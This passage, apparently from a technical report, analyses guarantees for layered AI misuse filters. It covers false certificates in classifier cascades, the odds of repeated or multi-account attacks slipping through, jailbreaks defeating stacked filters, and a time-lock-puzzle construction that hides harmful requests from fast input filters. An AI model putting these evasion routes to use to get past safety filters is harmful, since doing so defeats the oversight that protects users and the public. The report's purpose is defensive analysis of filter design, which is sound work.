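| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The cascade met the target in just over 90% of runs, consistent with the theoretical guarantee. The simple threshold failed about half the time because an observed rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. GPT-4 never met the target when it answered every case.

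These results certify agreement with people about which text is better, so they are not evidence about misuse. The guarantee would also need to change for misuse classifiers. It limits selective risk, which counts misses and false refusals together. To limit each separately, an operator would have to calibrate the clearing thresholds on harmful cases alone and the blocking thresholds on harmless ones.

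Kalan and colleagues limit the two kinds of error separately, but the margin in their theorem includes an unspecified constant, so an operator can't use it to calculate a sample size. They also show that a randomised rule can remove the margin. With a limit of 5% on misses and a margin of 1 point, the rule would follow the trained classifier five times out of six and otherwise clear nothing, which keeps the average miss rate within 5%. But if the rule makes a new random choice for each request, a user whose harmful request isn't cleared can send it again.

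### Certificates that do not carry over to the cascade

Testing a classifier on random cases certifies its average performance. Some image classifiers come with a stronger guarantee for individual inputs, called a robustness certificate. It guarantees that no change to the input smaller than a set size, ε, will change the classifier's answer. A certificate is sound if this is always true.

A cascade of such classifiers can use the first one that certifies its answer and adopt that classifier's certificate as its own. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can produce false certificates even when every classifier's own certificates are sound.

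The reason is easiest to see with two filters and two nearly identical requests, A and B, that differ by less than ε:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | harmless, can't certify | harmful, certified | harmful, certified |
| Request B | harmless, certified | harmful, can't certify | harmless, certified |

Each filter gives the same answer to both requests, so both filters' certificates hold. But the cascade blocks A with a guarantee that no small change to the request could alter the verdict, then clears B, which differs only slightly from A. Each certificate covers only its own filter's answer, and a small change to the request can change which filter answers.

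Mangal and colleagues measured the effect on 15 cascades that other researchers had trained to recognise handwritten digits or small colour photographs. For each image that a cascade classified correctly and certified, they searched for a nearby image that would change the answer. The table shows four of the cascades.

| Images | Best single classifier: correct and certified | Cascade: correct and certified | Cascade certificates proved false | Cascade: still correct after the search |
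|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller changes | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Digits, larger changes | 58.0% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 9.7% |
| Photographs, limit on each pixel | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| Photographs, limit on total change | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

The first cascade looks slightly better than its best member, but the search broke almost nine in ten of its certificates. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascades were almost always less robust than their best member. Their own figures show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all of which classify digits. The other eight still did better than their best member's certified rate after the search, though a more thorough search could have broken more of their certificates.

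They also describe a sound voting rule, which certifies a verdict only if it would still win even if every classifier without a certificate voted against it. With three equally weighted filters choosing between "block" and "clear", at least two must give the same certified verdict. The rule requires running every filter on every case, so it loses the cascade's saving in computation. In early experiments, it also had trouble improving on single classifiers.

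Cascades can still have a valid guarantee against small input changes if the proof accounts for the routing. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) groups inputs by the first classifier that doesn't abstain. It counts an error if any permitted change to an input would make that classifier answer wrongly, then adds up the risk over the stages. The result bounds the average risk over random inputs but doesn't certify any particular input.

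Certificates of this kind don't transfer easily to misuse filters, because the smallest numerical change to a text has little to do with how a person might reword it. The failure matters for filters mainly as a warning that the cascade may not give stable verdicts on reworded requests even when each filter has been shown to, so an operator still has to test the cascade itself.

### When an attacker chooses the requests

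Every guarantee based on random test cases assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for requests that the system misses, so a certified miss rate of 0.1% on random harmful requests doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds.

Even an attacker with no skill can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of N attempts does is

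1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a system's true miss rate is 0.1%, an operator who tests it on 2,995 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, and so does an attacker who makes 2,995 random attempts. An attacker who makes more attempts than the operator ran test cases will therefore often find misses that the test was too small to reveal.

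Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose half of all attackers face a miss rate of 0.2% because of the topic they ask about, and the other half face a rate of zero. The average is still 0.1%, but the share of attackers who succeed within 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 43%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed much more often than one who guesses at random.

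Limiting the number of attempts can help more than adding another filter. If the filters miss 0.1% of an attacker's requests and the service suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker has about a 1% chance of success before the suspension. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to about 63%. Harmless users whose ordinary work resembles misuse could also reach ten blocks quickly and be suspended.

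The switch from random inputs to ones an attacker chooses matters most for blind spots that the classifiers share. A shared blind spot that covers 1% of harmful requests adds one percentage point to the miss rate in a random test, but the miss rate is 100% for an attacker who has found it. Attackers have defeated layered pipelines stage by stage. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable share of known jailbreaks passed both an input and an output filter.

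Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no fixed defence can prevent this entirely. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026) summarises his proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails. It concludes that some prompt can always get past any finite set of them. This can't be true of a system that refuses everything, so the proof presumably concerns systems that have to be useful. The summary doesn't indicate how rare successful prompts are or how much work it takes to find one, and an operator's risk depends on both.

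Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible with or without the proof, but it conflicts with certification because each update invalidates a certificate for the whole cascade.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

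Ball and colleagues prove that, for some language models, an input filter can't tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. An attacker seals a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent, and only the model has enough time to open the puzzle.

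The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept.
- The filter uses much less computation than the model. This is true of most current filters, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.
- The filter can't read the model's weights or activations.
- The model behaves in a particular way, recovering sealed requests and following them.

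The last assumption has the weakest connection to practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in the first version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that their model may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that stole over $60 million. They also argue that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model. This is a good argument when the outside party is a regulator, but a developer who filters its own model needs protection for only that model and can inspect it.

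Adding more weak filters doesn't avoid the theorem, because a chain of them is itself a weak filter as long as its total computation stays well below the model's. A powerful last stage avoids it only if the harmful request reaches that stage. A first-stage screen that can't distinguish these hidden requests from innocent prompts must escalate both at nearly the same rate. If it escalates 10% of innocent prompts, it would also escalate about 10% of the hidden requests, and the stronger filter would never receive the other 90%.

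The theorem doesn't cover probes on the protected model's activations, because they read the model's internals. This fits the good results for probes in the cascades described earlier, but it doesn't prove that a probe would catch such requests.

Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about output filters that holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. In that setting, recognising the harm can take far more computation than either the filter or the model has. Their example is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Much of what misuse filters detect, such as usable instructions for a weapon, is closer to that easy case, so the theorem is less relevant to them.

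### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a positive result. They combine several models that write answers, at least s of which should be safe, without knowing which ones. The method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written that answer.
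3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again, and abstain after R rejections.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models give an answer probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, the method accepts it with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If one model gives an answer a probability of 50% and the other two each give it 0.001%, the method accepts it only 0.006% of the time.

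The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 4, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most four in a million, however badly the third model behaves. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", without assuming independence.

The drawback is that the method may abstain often unless most of the models are safe and the safe ones often give similar probabilities to the same answers. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1), it abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time. This limit is 35% for R = 10. Getting it below 1% takes R = 44, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Long answers from different language models may have almost no overlap, so the method could abstain nearly always.

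Overlap is much less of a problem for filters, which choose between only two answers. Kalai and colleagues note that for binary decisions, overlap is the same as agreement. With three filters that give fixed verdicts and s = 2, the method becomes a cautious majority vote that returns a unanimous verdict at once. When the vote is split, it abstains with probability (1/2)^R and otherwise returns the majority verdict.

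The assumption about safe models is harder to meet. A filter is "safe" for a harmful request if it rarely clears that request, so the guarantee is useful only if at least two of the three filters are reliable on it. If all three share a blind spot, the system could clear the request every time without violating the bound. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. They expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models separately.

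An attacker can also weaken the method when the assumption holds. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that consensus sampling becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes a variant that monitors acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excludes models that appear unsafe. The original bound already allows for such an adversary, so the risk presumably rises towards the bound. The bound also applies to only one request at a time, so over 1,000 attempts the limit on the chance of at least one unsafe answer can be up to 1,000 times as high.
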